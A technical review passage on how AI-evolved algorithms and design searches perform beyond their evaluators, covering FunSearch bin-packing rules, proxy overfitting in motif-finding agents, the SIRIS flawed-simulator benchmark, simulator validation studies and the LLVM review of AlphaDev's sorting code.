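Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must go permanently into a bin before the next one appears. First fit puts each item in the earliest-opened bin that has room for it, while best fit puts it in the fullest bin that has room. Both open a new bin only when no open bin has room.

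The usual score is excess bins, the number of bins a rule uses beyond a lower bound, as a percentage of that bound. The simplest bound is the total size of the items divided by the bin capacity, rounded up. Even a perfect online rule would usually have some excess, because this bound does not account for individual item sizes or arrival order.

Suppose each bin has a capacity of 150 and items of 70, 65, 80, 85, 30 and 80 arrive in that order. The table compares best fit with a gap-avoiding rule, a simplified version of one that an AI search found. This rule puts each item in the fullest bin that can hold it if that would leave at most 7 units free. Otherwise, it puts the item in the first bin, possibly a new one, that would have more than 21 units left.

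| Item | Best fit: bin (space left) | Bins so far | Gap-avoiding rule: bin (space left) | Bins so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | A (80) | 1 | A (80) | 1 |
| 65 | A (15) | 1 | B (85) | 2 |
| 80 | B (70) | 2 | A (0) | 2 |
| 85 | C (65) | 3 | B (0) | 2 |
| 30 | C (35) | 3 | C (120) | 3 |
| 80 | D (70) | 4 | C (40) | 3 |

The items total 410 and each bin holds 150, so the lower bound is three bins (410/150 = 2.73). Best fit uses four, 33% more than the lower bound, and the gap-avoiding rule uses three. First fit also uses four, and differs from best fit only in putting the fifth item in bin B.

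Best fit makes its mistake on the second item, which it puts in bin A, leaving a gap of 15. That space is wasted if no item is smaller than 20. But if the sequence had ended after two items, best fit would have done better, using one bin instead of two.

### FunSearch's rules and their first tests

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, Google DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaEvolve. For bin packing, a language model writes a short function that takes the size of the arriving item and the space left in each bin, and returns a priority for each bin. A fixed program puts the item in the bin with the highest priority. The search starts from the best-fit heuristic and keeps the functions that pack the training instances into the fewest bins.

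Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the search on items from two size distributions. The first imitates the OR-Library, a standard collection of test problems, with sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. The second is a Weibull distribution, which they chose because it resembles many real scheduling workloads. With their settings, sizes average about 40, about 8% of items are smaller than 20, and bins hold 100.

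*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* used separate instances for training and testing, according to its supplement. For the OR-Library problems, it trained on 20 generated instances of 120 items each, chose the best rule on 20 more instances of 250 items each, and tested that rule on the library's own sets, OR1 to OR4. For the Weibull problems, it trained on only five instances of 5,000 items each and tested on new instances of up to 100,000 items. It also excluded rules that used the number of bins directly, so that a rule would not be tied to one problem size.

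The table gives their results. The last two columns convert the percentages into approximate numbers of bins, using the average item size.

| Test set | Items per instance | Excess, best fit | Excess, FunSearch | Extra bins, best fit | Extra bins, FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 120 | 5.81% | 5.30% | 3 | 3 |
| OR2 | 250 | 6.06% | 4.19% | 6 | 4 |
| OR3 | 500 | 5.37% | 3.11% | 11 | 6 |
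| OR4 | 1,000 | 4.94% | 2.47% | 20 | 10 |
| Weibull 5k | 5,000 | 3.98% | 0.68% | 80 | 14 |
| Weibull 10k | 10,000 | 3.90% | 0.32% | 157 | 13 |
| Weibull 100k | 100,000 | 3.79% | 0.03% | 1,520 | 12 |

FunSearch's rules beat best fit on every set, and by more on longer sequences. On the Weibull sets, the number of bins the rule wastes hardly changes with length. It seems to be fixed at about a dozen, probably the bins that have not yet received a well-fitting item when the sequence ends, while best fit wastes bins at a steady rate throughout. The rule is therefore excellent for 100,000 items, but this pattern suggests that its advantage would disappear on short sequences.

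Luck in the search explains little of the result. In ten repeat runs, the evolved rules had an average excess of 0.44% on the Weibull 10k set, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The published rule is about one standard deviation better than this average, and every run beat best fit.

An outside replication also found a gain on the OR-Library sets, though a smaller one. For *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models*, Saketos, Kaltenbach and colleagues (2025) wrote their own version of FunSearch that used a different language model. Their rule matched FunSearch's 5.30% excess on OR1. On OR4 its excess was 3.92%, better than best fit's 4.94% but much worse than FunSearch's 2.47%.

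Later search systems adopted the same kind of test. *GigaEvo* (2025), for example, reports an excess of 0.55% on Weibull items after about 200 calls to a language model, compared with 0.68% for FunSearch. These results compare the search systems but don't measure how the rules perform on other kinds of items.

### Ten rules on twelve datasets

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five evolved rules with five designed by people, including first fit and best fit, on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Three of the evolved rules came from FunSearch and two from Evolution of Heuristics, a later system that evolves descriptions of ideas along with code. Bin capacities range from 50 to 1.5 million, and only one dataset has Weibull item sizes.

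| Rule | Search system | Training sizes | Average excess on the 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS1 | FunSearch | Uniform | Second of ten overall; tied for first on one dataset |
| FS2 | FunSearch | Uniform | Best on one dataset; eighth overall |
| FSW | FunSearch | Weibull | Worst on every dataset |
| EoC | Evolution of Heuristics, code only | Weibull | Fourth overall; best on the Weibull dataset, tied for first on another |
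| EoH | Evolution of Heuristics | Weibull | Never best and never worst on any dataset |

The figures in the previous table come from the rules FS1 and FSW. Best fit ranked first overall, and first or tied for first on 10 of the 12 datasets. Its excess averaged 5.85%, while FSW's averaged 113.21%, so FSW needed roughly twice as many bins. FSW came last even on the Weibull dataset, which uses the same bin capacity as FSW's training instances but different Weibull settings.

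The evolved rules did well on some instances. In the median dataset, EoC produced the best packing, or tied for best, on 50% of instances, compared with 92% for best fit and 18% for first fit. A rule can also be best or tied on most instances without having the lowest average excess. On one dataset, EoH was best or tied on 81% of instances, but its average excess was 10.3%, compared with 9.6% for the leading rules.

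FS1's second place is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. Its thresholds are fixed numbers of units, chosen for bins with a capacity of 150 units. In a bin with a capacity of 10,000, almost any placement leaves more than 21 units free, so FS1 takes the first bin with room unless some bin offers a nearly perfect fit. On datasets with large bins, it therefore behaves much like first fit. It probably did well there because first fit is a good simple rule, not because its thresholds still suited the items.

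Sim and colleagues also retuned the numbers in each evolved rule, using five instances from its training distribution. Over the whole collection, the change in average excess ranged from 2.5% worse to 0.9% better. They never retuned a rule for the datasets on which it had failed, so the experiment doesn't establish their suggestion that the rules are too specialized for any amount of tuning to help.

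The retuned FS1 did worse than the original on all four OR-Library sets. On OR4, its excess was 5.16%, compared with 2.47% before retuning and 4.94% for best fit. Five training instances were evidently too few to set the rule's 20 numbers without overfitting.

### Mapping where each rule wins

To find out which problems suit which rule, Sim and colleagues used instance space analysis, which maps test problems by their measurable features. They first searched for instances on which one of the ten rules used fewer bins than all the others, by reordering items with sizes between 20 and 100. They collected 100 such instances for each rule except next fit, a simple rule that keeps only one bin open, for which they found none.

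They then treated each instance as a time series, calculated 209 features, and used the ten most informative to place the instances on a two-dimensional map. The instances won by evolved rules mostly lie apart from those won by human-designed rules, with some overlap in the middle. Rules trained on Weibull sizes win in a different region from rules trained on uniform sizes. FS1 wins in the same region as best fit.

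Each rule was also tested on the 800 instances that other rules had won. The table shows the share of these instances on which the rule came within 1% of the winner, along with the same measure on the 12 datasets.

| Rule | Instances made for the map | The 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| FS2 | 28% | 27% |
| FS1 | 20% | 30% |
| Best fit | 12% | 40% |
| EoC | 10% | 13% |
| FSW | 0% | 0.07% |

FS2 ranks first on the map's instances but eighth on the datasets by average excess. Sim and colleagues explain that the item sizes in all the map's instances come from one distribution, the same one on which FunSearch trained FS2. They conclude that such rules generalize "within this distribution but not across distributions". FS2 handled a new and deliberately difficult order of items well, but not new item sizes.

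The 12 datasets are a severe test. Many come from research on offline packing, where the solver sees all the items first, and Sim and colleagues shuffled the items to make online problems. Most have far fewer items than the 5,000 on which FunSearch trained FSW. Switching datasets therefore changes the size distribution, the capacity and the sequence length together, and the averages cannot show how much each contributed to a rule's failure.

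### What the evolved rules do

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains why the rules succeed on their own distributions. Several of FS1's 11 conditions never affect the outcome, and the remaining ones act much like the gap-avoiding rule in the six-item example. When Herrmann and Pallez compared FS1 with a simplified version, the two used the same number of bins on 68.8% of instances and differed by one bin on the rest.

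FS1 beats best fit by about 2% on instances with 500 items. It can do this because no item is smaller than 20, so any gap below 20 is wasted, and because many items are still to come, so a bin left open will probably receive an item that fits better. With fewer than 90 items, best fit does better on average.

FSW is much harder to read. Its code computes a priority from a formula with squares and cubes, reverses its sign for every bin the item would not fill exactly, and then subtracts from each bin's priority that of the bin before it. Herrmann and Pallez could not predict its behavior from the code, so they compared its choices with those of worst fit, which always uses the emptiest open bin. FSW fills a bin exactly if it can. Otherwise, it usually takes the emptiest bin where the item would leave more than about 20 units, a threshold that does not appear in the code. If there is no such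 bin, it opens a new one. This description is approximate, but it relies on the same two conditions as FS1. FSW also does worse than best fit on short sequences.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed the general strategy. They wrote that their rules use the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight, which avoids small gaps that no item is likely to fill. Herrmann and Pallez turned it into a family of rules with two adjustable thresholds, *a* and *b*:

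1. If the item would leave at most *a* units in some bin, use the tightest such bin.
2. Otherwise, consider only the bins where it would leave more than *b* units, and choose among them by first fit, best fit or worst fit.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

For FunSearch's uniform sizes, the best setting was *a* = 5 and *b* = 24 with first fit, which used 0.71% fewer bins than FS1 and 2.71% fewer than best fit. For the Weibull sizes, the best setting was *a* = 1 and *b* = 21 with worst fit, which used 0.12% fewer bins than FSW, 0.15% fewer than EoH and 3.39% fewer than best fit. Many nearby settings did almost as well. Finding the thresholds took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas evolving the rules had taken thousands or millions of calls to a language model.

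Herrmann and Pallez then tried other uniform and Weibull distributions and chose new thresholds for their rules on each one. The best of their rules beat all the evolved and standard rules they tested. This comparison favors their rules because they adapted them to every distribution but left the evolved ones unchanged. Running FunSearch again for each distribution would have been fairer. On the original distributions, for which both kinds of rules had been specialized, their simpler rules beat the evolved ones by less than 1%.

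Even so, the experiment shows that the underlying idea transfers better than the evolved code, as long as someone resets the thresholds. Otherwise, the simple rules can also fail badly. For example, if every item had size 20, the rule with the Weibull thresholds would put only three in each bin, because a fourth would leave 20 units free, which the rule forbids. Best fit would put five in each bin.

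Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that it helped them to know that something better than best fit existed. They consider the evolved rules useful as evidence that an improvement was possible, but do not regard them as a mathematical discovery. They found no earlier research on online packing for these distributions, so best fit may have been an easy rule to beat.

### Training on more varied items

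If a rule fails because its training instances were too alike, more varied training should help. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RAISE* with newly evolved rules. They trained most of the rules on five Weibull instances and measured the rules' excess on five other distributions. The table gives results for 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200.

| Item sizes | Best fit | EoH | ReEvo | EoH-S | RAISE |
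|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.72% | 5.18% | 5.47% | 2.32% | 1.95% |
| Normal | 2.80% | 6.31% | 6.54% | 3.01% | 2.91% |
| Lognormal | 1.91% | 1.32% | 0.71% | 1.33% | 1.25% |
| Exponential | 0.30% | 5.30% | 3.01% | 0.44% | 0.31% |
| Triangular | 3.01% | 5.77% | 3.22% | 2.04% | 1.92% |
| Average | 1.95% | 4.78% | 3.79% | 1.83% | 1.67% |

Heuristics from EoH and from ReEvo, another search system, did worse than best fit on four of the five distributions and better on the lognormal one. The failure to transfer therefore isn't specific to FunSearch's rules or to the unusual datasets that Sim and colleagues used.

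The last two systems train on more varied problems. *EoH-S* (2025) uses 128 Weibull instances with different shapes, scales and lengths. RAISE starts with the usual five instances, but every few rounds it searches for a nearby distribution of item sizes on which the current best rule performs badly, and adds an instance from that distribution to the training set. Both systems had a lower average excess than best fit, though best fit still did better on three of the five distributions.

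RAISE's users must choose how far it may move from the original instances. Liu and colleagues tried four values for this setting, and RAISE beat best fit on average with only two of them. Instance length also matters. With 5,000 or 10,000 items, RAISE beat best fit at all four bin capacities tested, but with 1,000 items it did so at only one.

### Memorization, transfer and working systems

These studies use two kinds of held-out test. The first uses new instances from the training distribution to check for memorization, where a rule fits accidental features of its training instances. FunSearch's published rules clearly pass this test, and the retuned FS1 fails it. The second uses new distributions to check for transfer, which is whether the rule still works when item sizes, capacities or sequence lengths change. FSW passes the first test with an excess of 0.03% but fails the second with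 an excess of 113%.

Longer sequences with the same item sizes fall somewhere in between. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that their rule generalizes across problem sizes, and it did on the larger instances they tested. But a rule that keeps bins open for later items benefits from a longer sequence, so shorter sequences would have been a harder test.

Neither kind of test covers a working system. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention scheduling jobs on computer clusters as an application, but jobs finish and release their space, while items in these tests never leave their bins. In the six-item example, bin A always has a gap of 15. If the items were jobs, that gap would grow to 80 when the job of size 65 finished. Avoiding small gaps helps less when they are temporary, and how much less depends on how long jobs run, which these evaluators don't include.

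A machine also has several resources. A job that fits the remaining processors almost exactly may leave half the memory free but unusable, so a tight fit in one resource can be a poor fit overall. Both complications apply to AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centers, so results from one-dimensional packing are weak evidence for or against it.

### Where the workload is known and stable

Someone who packs the same kinds of items every day can reasonably choose the rule that works best for those items, regardless of how it performs on unrelated datasets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected FunSearch to be useful in this way, through "automatically tailored algorithms". Herrmann and Pallez agree that such specialized rules can be useful in specific applied settings.

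FSW uses about 3.4% fewer bins than best fit on the Weibull 10k set. If each bin were a server or a truck, that saving could easily repay the cost of a search. If the items changed, the operator could search again or reset two thresholds. The tests by Sim and colleagues are therefore evidence against using an evolved rule unchanged on a new workload, but not against evolving one for a workload that someone has measured and continues to monitor.

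Even on a stable workload, an average score can hide how a rule performs in some cases. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for a related problem, in which a rule must accept or reject each request for a batch with limited capacity without knowing how many more will come. They used real requests to language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, training on two days of requests and testing on five later days.

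Rules evolved for the best average improvement admitted 30% more value than first come, first served, averaged over five searches. But they did worse than that policy on 7.5% of the request streams, and on the worst 5% of streams they admitted an average of 9.2% less. The losses were mostly on short streams, because the rules turned down low-value requests to wait for better ones and the streams ended before those arrived. FS1 and FSW take the same risk when they leave a bin open for later items.

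Karimi and colleagues then changed the evaluator to score each rule by its average result on the worst 5% of streams, relative to first come, first served. The resulting rules improved the overall average by only 12%, but did worse than first come, first served on fewer than 0.01% of streams. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a bad stream does, and an operator has to decide that before the search begins.

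## Controlled experiments with imperfect simulators and proxies

Comparisons of finished chip layouts and packing rules show that evaluator scores and results differ, but the designs usually differ in several ways at once. To isolate the evaluator's effect, researchers score the same candidates with an evaluator that uses little compute and a more accurate one, or they add a known flaw to a simulator and record which decisions the flaw changes.

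### A small genomic proxy and the full benchmark

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had language-model agents write programs that find DNA motifs, the short recurring patterns to which a particular protein binds. Each program reads DNA sequences that the protein binds and returns a motif. The evaluator scores how well the motif separates those sequences from control sequences, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

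During the search, a proxy evaluator scored the agents' programs on synthetic data for 15 proteins. Smith later scored the saved programs on a benchmark with real data for 53 proteins. Proxy scores can slightly exceed 1, probably because the evaluator also rewards speed.

All the agents used the same language model, GLM-4.7. Smith compared ten versions of an iterative loop, which differed mainly in how much of the scientific method the prompt required, such as writing predictions and keeping notes on failed attempts. Two other pools held programs that the model wrote in a single attempt, without feedback. The full scientific-method prompt produced 114 of these programs and a plain prompt produced 88. Smith scored 83 of those 88 on the benchmark.

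The one-shot pools isolate the selection effect, because no program in them had adapted to the proxy. The proxy and benchmark scores rose together for most programs, but not for those with proxy scores above about 0.87. Smith then simulated a search that draws programs from a pool and keeps the one with the best proxy score, running it 5,000 times for each number of draws. As the number of draws increased, the winner's benchmark score rose and then leveled off for the plain pool, but fell for the scientific-method pool.

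A single program caused the fall, which is an example in real data of the rare-bug problem from the theory of selection. The program had the highest proxy score of the 114 but did badly on the benchmark. A search that draws 15 programs at random picks it about 13% of the time, while a search that draws all 114 always picks it.

The plain pool contained no such program, so it did not decline. This absence is weak evidence that the plain prompt prevents such programs. If both prompts produced them at a rate of one per 114 draws, 83 draws would still contain none about 48% of the time.

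The proxy was also poor at finding the best program. The one-shot program with the highest benchmark score, 0.876, had a proxy score of 0.802, only half a standard deviation above its pool's average.

### Higher proxy scores from longer searches

Iteration pushed proxy scores far beyond what one-shot programs reached, and the gap between proxy and benchmark scores grew. In one run that reached a proxy score of 1.02, the benchmark score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 by the middle of the run and then fell to 0.699. Smith also ran three evolutionary search systems similar to AlphaEvolve. In runs that reached a proxy score of about 1.0, programs from the end scored only 0.58 to 0.60 on the benchmark, and some found no motif in real data. Programs from the middle of the runs scored around 0.86.

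The best benchmark score in the study, 0.882, came from a run whose proxy score never exceeded 0.836. Two repeats of that run scored 0.805 and 0.702, so much of the result was due to luck.

The simplest loop gave the model little more than the problem and its last attempt. On the proxy, the loop's runs beat the expected best of 15 one-shot programs by an average of 0.044. On the benchmark, however, the loop's best program scored 0.874, while the best of 197 one-shot programs scored 0.876. Comparing the loop with the best of so many programs puts it at a disadvantage, but the result provides no evidence that the proxy gain carried over.

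Gains made on a small test set can carry over to new data, as they did in one search that stopped well short of a perfect score. Before these experiments, Smith's agents had developed a motif finder called DALE with feedback on 15 real datasets, where the best score was 0.846. DALE beat STREME, a standard tool, by 0.040 on 117 other datasets and by 0.039 on all 132, including the original 15.

### One altered computation in a simulator

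SIRIS uses 29 pairs of problems to test whether a language model can tell when a flaw in a simulator makes the simulator's recommendation wrong. Hwang and colleagues built the pairs because language models increasingly make this judgment themselves when they run design searches.

For each request to the simulated language-model service, a GPU processes the prompt and stores intermediate results in a cache. The same GPU or another one then generates the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words). The study covers three design problems, with four candidate designs each, and seven alterations to the simulator.

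| Design problem | What the altered simulator gets wrong | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine receives each request | Credits reuse of cached text only up to 512 tokens, or only in blocks of 256 | 12 |
| Where to generate the answer once a GPU has read the prompt | Gives each pair of GPUs its own network link | 6 |
| How much of a prompt to read in one step | Looks up or adds up the cost of a step incorrectly (four versions) | 11 |

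The correct answer is the design with the lowest 95th-percentile delay in the reference simulator, which is the unaltered version. In each pair, the altered simulator's recommended design is correct for one workload and incorrect for the other.

The next table shows one pair from the second design problem, with delays in seconds. The last two designs both move the work to the machine with the fewest requests, but only one counts requests still in transit.

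| Design | Workload 1, altered | Workload 1, reference | Workload 2, altered | Workload 2, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the same machine | 3.465 | 3.465 | 1.816 | 1.816 |
| Move to the next machine | 3.771 | 3.771 | 2.424 | 2.424 |
| Fewest requests, ignoring transfers | 3.769 | 3.769 | 2.425 | 2.425 |
| Fewest requests, counting transfers | 2.826 | 3.030 | 1.649 | 2.056 |

The altered simulator ranks the last design first on both workloads. Only that design sends several transfers from one GPU to different machines at once. These transfers should queue for the GPU's single network connection, but the altered simulator runs them in parallel. This makes the design look faster than it is, by 0.20 seconds on workload 1 and by 0.41 seconds on workload 2, where each transfer is about twice as large. The design's predicted lead over staying on the same machine is 0.64 seconds on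 workload 1 and 0.17 seconds on workload 2. The error exceeds the lead only on workload 2, where the design would be slower than staying on the same machine if the simulator queued the transfers.

The size of an error does not by itself show whether the recommendation is wrong. In one of the routing problems, the altered simulator overestimated the recommended design's delay by 49%, but the recommendation was still right. On workload 2 above, a 20% underestimate of the delay was enough to make the recommendation wrong.

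### Judgment scores for thirteen models

Hwang and colleagues define judgment as the mean of two accuracies:

judgment = (accuracy on upheld problems + accuracy on overturned problems) / 2

A model that always follows the simulator's recommendation gets every upheld problem right and every overturned problem wrong, so it scores (100 + 0)/2 = 50. A search that keeps the top-scoring design behaves the same way. A model that always rejects the recommendation cannot score above 50 either, because it gets every upheld problem wrong. Choosing at random among four designs scores 25 on average.

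Thirteen models attempted all 58 problems three times, so each model made 87 attempts at a pair. The models could read the altered simulator's code, cost figures, predictions and logs, but could not run or change anything. After each model chose a design, Hwang and colleagues asked it to review the choice and name any simulator flaw it considered important, without hinting at whether the choice was correct. The table shows the final choices.

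| Model | Upheld problems correct | Overturned problems correct | Judgment | Pairs solved (of 87) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 99% | 95 | 79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79% | 93% | 86 | 65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77% | 56% | 67 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 37% | 66 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 39% | 63 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82% | 45% | 63 | 30 |
| Grok 4.6 | 95% | 30% | 63 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 23% | 60 | 20 |
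| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99% | 18% | 59 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83% | 22% | 52 | 14 |
| Grok 4.5 | 100% | 2% | 51 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% | 6% | 51 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 0% | 49 | 0 |

Only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved more than half of the pairs. Several other models did little better than always trusting the simulator. Newer models tended to do better than older ones from the same company.

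The problems were easy with accurate evidence. With the reference simulator, twelve of the thirteen models scored 97 or more and Grok 4.7 scored 90. Without a simulator, all thirteen scored between 20 and 37. Every model scored higher with the flawed simulator than with none, so it was still useful.

### Finding a flaw and judging its effect

A separate language model recorded whether each response named the flaw that Hwang and colleagues had introduced. Of the 2,262 responses, 1,238 named it, and 319 of those (26%) still chose the wrong design. In 190 of the 319, the model being tested kept a recommendation that the flaw had made wrong, in 102 it abandoned a correct one, and in 27 it replaced one wrong design with another.

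Responses that named the flaw were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, so noticing it probably helps. But the two best models named the flaw in nearly every response, which explains part of the difference. Among the other eleven models' responses, those that named it were right 68% of the time.

The two best models also tended to make a different mistake, which was to abandon a correct recommendation. They did this in 25 of the 29 cases where they named the flaw and then chose wrongly. Among the eight models for which Hwang and colleagues measured the effect on delay, abandoning a correct recommendation raised the delay by a median of 14%, and keeping a wrong one raised it by 24%.

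Finding a flaw requires comparing the simulator with a description of the real system, but deciding whether the flaw matters also requires estimating how much it changes each design's result on the given workload. On workload 1 above, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the recommended design's true delay at about 3.03 seconds, which was still the lowest, and kept the design. Gemini 3.8 Flash made a similar estimate on workload 2 and correctly switched designs. On workload 1, it identified the same flaw but wrongly switched without making an estimate, citing severe congestion.

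Telling models to look for flaws had mixed results. Hwang and colleagues instructed three models to read the simulator's code and check it against the system description before choosing. With this instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol named the flaw in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112. It solved 25 more overturned problems but 16 fewer upheld ones. GPT-5.6 Luna also named the flaw more often, but solved slightly fewer problems in total. GPT-6.1 Sol, which already read the relevant code, hardly changed. The instruction itself may have suggested that something was wrong.

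A more specific instruction worked better in two small extra batches. Hwang and colleagues told the models to consider whether the flaw affects all designs equally and whether there is evidence that it overturns an existing lead. The models solved 74 of 120 pairs, up from 61, mostly because they abandoned fewer correct recommendations.

### What the reference simulator leaves open

SIRIS takes its correct answers from an imperfect simulator. Hwang and colleagues ran one comparison on real hardware, with four scheduling policies on two GPUs. The policy that both versions of the simulator recommended had the shortest wait for the first token in all eight runs. Throughput measurements were too noisy to identify a winner. The test therefore includes no case where rejecting a simulator's recommendation improved a real system.

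The study covers one domain and one family of simulators, and it tests one flaw at a time, whereas in practice several flaws may add up or cancel out. Hwang and colleagues also chose alterations that could change which design is best on some workloads, and they built the problem set so that the best design does change in half of the problems. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often the flaws of a working simulator lead to a wrong choice.

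### Processor simulators compared with real machines

Computer architects have some evidence on that question because they sometimes build the machines they simulate. Stanford's FLASH project had a working multiprocessor by 2000, after about six years of using simulators to design it. In *FLASH vs. (Simulated) FLASH*, Gibson, Kunz and colleagues compared the simulators' predictions with the machine's performance on four test programs. Before tuning, one simulator's predicted running times on four processors were 7% too low for one program, 39% too low for another and 53% too high for a third.

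Despite these errors in absolute values, most of the simulators predicted trends well, such as how much a program speeds up on more processors. The failures came from effects that the simulators left out. The simplest simulator omitted the operating system and the TLB, a small table where the processor keeps recent translations of memory addresses. It predicted a good speedup for a sorting program that ran only 5.3 times faster on 16 processors.

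Leaving out the TLB also led to a ranking error. Earlier researchers, whose simulator had no TLB, recommended setting a Fourier-transform program to suit the processor's cache. On the real machine, setting it to suit the TLB improved performance by 14% on one processor. A similar change to the sorting program improved performance by 31%.

More detailed simulators were not always more accurate. The most detailed processor model ran the test programs 20% to 30% too fast because it omitted special cases that slow the real chip down. A much simpler model with an artificially raised clock speed came within 5% on two of the four programs, although choosing that clock speed required either the real machine or knowledge of the programs. Gibson and colleagues also suspect that some of their finer design choices changed performance by less than the simulators' error.

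*FLASH vs. (Simulated) FLASH* calls for validation against hardware, but a simulator that passes small tests can still be inaccurate on whole programs. *Measuring Experimental Error in Microprocessor Simulation* describes tuning a simulator to match an Alpha workstation. The average error fell to 2% on 21 microbenchmarks, but on larger programs it fell only from 40% to just under 20%. In some cases, validated simulators would have led researchers to different conclusions about performance optimizations.

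Nowatzki, Menon and colleagues (2015) warn in *Architectural Simulators Considered Harmful* that relative trends may not hold when a simulator's errors interact with the technique being evaluated. The network-link flaw in SIRIS is an example.

### Wireless networks and the right amount of detail

Heidemann, Bulusu and colleagues (2001), in *Effects of Detail in Wireless Network Simulation*, report cases where omitting a detail changed the result of a comparison and others where it did not. They simulated the energy use of four protocols for routing messages between battery-powered devices. When the simulator counted only the energy for sending and receiving, protocols that find routes only when needed used much less energy than those that constantly update their routes. When it also counted the energy radios use while listening, the four protocols differed by only a few percent. Listening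 took about 71% as much power as sending, so sending fewer messages saved little energy.

A simulator can also mislead by accurately modeling the wrong hardware. In a comparison of three ways to spread data through a sensor network, the three did not differ significantly under an energy model based on ordinary Wi-Fi radios, but they differed clearly under a model of radios that save energy by taking turns. Heidemann and colleagues do not consider the Wi-Fi result technically wrong, but a sensor network that has to run for a long time should not use ordinary Wi-Fi radios.

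Crude models were good enough in two other cases. In one, a robot follows another by detecting its radio signals. Adding random errors of up to 50% to the simulated radio range hardly changed how well the robot kept its distance, because it continually corrects its speed. Heidemann and colleagues had not yet repeated this test with physical robots.

The other was a method for estimating a device's position from the radio beacons it can detect. The simulator assumed that every radio reaches exactly 8.94 meters in all directions. In an empty parking lot, this assumption correctly predicted whether a device could detect a beacon at 68 of 78 points, and the simulated position errors closely matched the measured ones. The method's errors were much larger than those of the radio model. Indoors, the assumption failed because walls and the placement of the radios made the range vary from 4.6 to 22.3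 meters.

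## Library routines and compiler heuristics accepted after benchmark runs

An evaluator can time a software design directly on the kind of processor that users have, without a simulator. The score can still differ from deployed performance because the test inputs may be unusual, the timing conditions may favor one candidate, or the routine may take up only a small part of a program's running time.

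AlphaDev's sorting routines are a well-documented case because they went through public review before entering LLVM, an open-source collection of compilers and libraries. LLVM's C++ library, libc++, includes std::sort, a function that programs call to put data in order.

### AlphaDev's two scores

Mankowitz and colleagues set up the search as a single-player game. At each step, a neural network receives the program so far and the contents of the processor's registers and memory after that program has run on test data. The network suggests instructions and separately predicts correctness and running time, and a tree search uses these outputs to look several steps ahead.

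The speed part of the reward was either the instruction count or the measured running time. Mankowitz and colleagues compared the two scores by generating correct sorting programs of various lengths and timing them. A fixed routine always sorts the same number of elements, while a variable one sorts any number up to its limit, so it needs branches.

| Routine | Correlation between length and running time | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, human benchmark |
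|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 3 elements | 1.00 | 17 | 18 |
| Fixed, 4 elements | 1.00 | 28 | 28 |
| Fixed, 5 elements | 0.98 | 42 | 46 |
| Variable, up to 3 | 0.65 | 21 | 33 |
| Variable, up to 4 | −0.02 | 37 | 66 |
| Variable, up to 5 | −0.68 | 63 | 115 |

For the largest variable routine, longer programs tended to be faster, probably because a program with branches executes only some of its instructions on any one input. When AlphaDev was rewarded for measured time, its variable routines ran 4% to 6% faster than the human benchmarks. Its solution to a programming-contest problem had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution, but ran 12% faster because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions.

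Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a stochastic search similar to simulated annealing. It failed when it started from nothing, but when it started from a nearly optimal human program, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed routines and used less computing. For three elements, an exhaustive search proved that no correct program has fewer than 17 instructions.

### The LLVM review

Only the fixed-length sorting routines went into libc++. The AlphaDev team translated them from processor instructions into C++, so each user's compiler generates its own instructions. For sorting five elements, the team chose a 43-instruction program over the 42-instruction one because it led to more efficient C++.

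Gelmi (2022) submitted the patch *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* to libc++ in January 2022, with benchmarks from isolated Intel, ARM and AMD machines. Louis Dionne, the libc++ maintainer with the final say, approved it that April.

One reviewer noticed that the new code performed poorly when sorting four elements. Gelmi, a member of the AlphaDev team, replied that it was very good on random data and looked bad only when the benchmark sorted the same ordering over and over. A processor predicts which way each branch will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong. With the same ordering repeated, the predictions were soon right every time, so the old branching code ran unrealistically fast.

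In later benchmarks, which version of the library was faster depended on the order of the input. *Modify std::sort* (Vaish, 2022) proposed a rewrite of that function and timed it against versions of the library from before and after AlphaDev's change. The older version took 5.5 nanoseconds per element on four random 64-bit integers and 1.5 on four already in order, while the newer version took 2.0 on both.

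The reviewers also found a case in which the new code was slower on random data. Where the code was faster, it was because the compiler turned its comparisons into conditional moves, instructions that choose between two values without branching. The compiler did not do this when Gelmi tried the code on optional integers, which may have no value. Sorting four or five of them became about 14% slower on ARM, with no clear change on Intel.

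The new code also makes more comparisons on average, so it would slow down a program in which each comparison takes a long time. At Dionne's suggestion, Gelmi restricted it to plain numbers with simple built-in comparisons, and Dionne then called the change a "no-brainer".

The review also improved the correctness tests. The existing tests checked only that the output was in order, so a faulty routine could pass by overwriting every element with the same value. Gelmi added checks that the output contains the same elements as the input.

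### From 70% to about 1%

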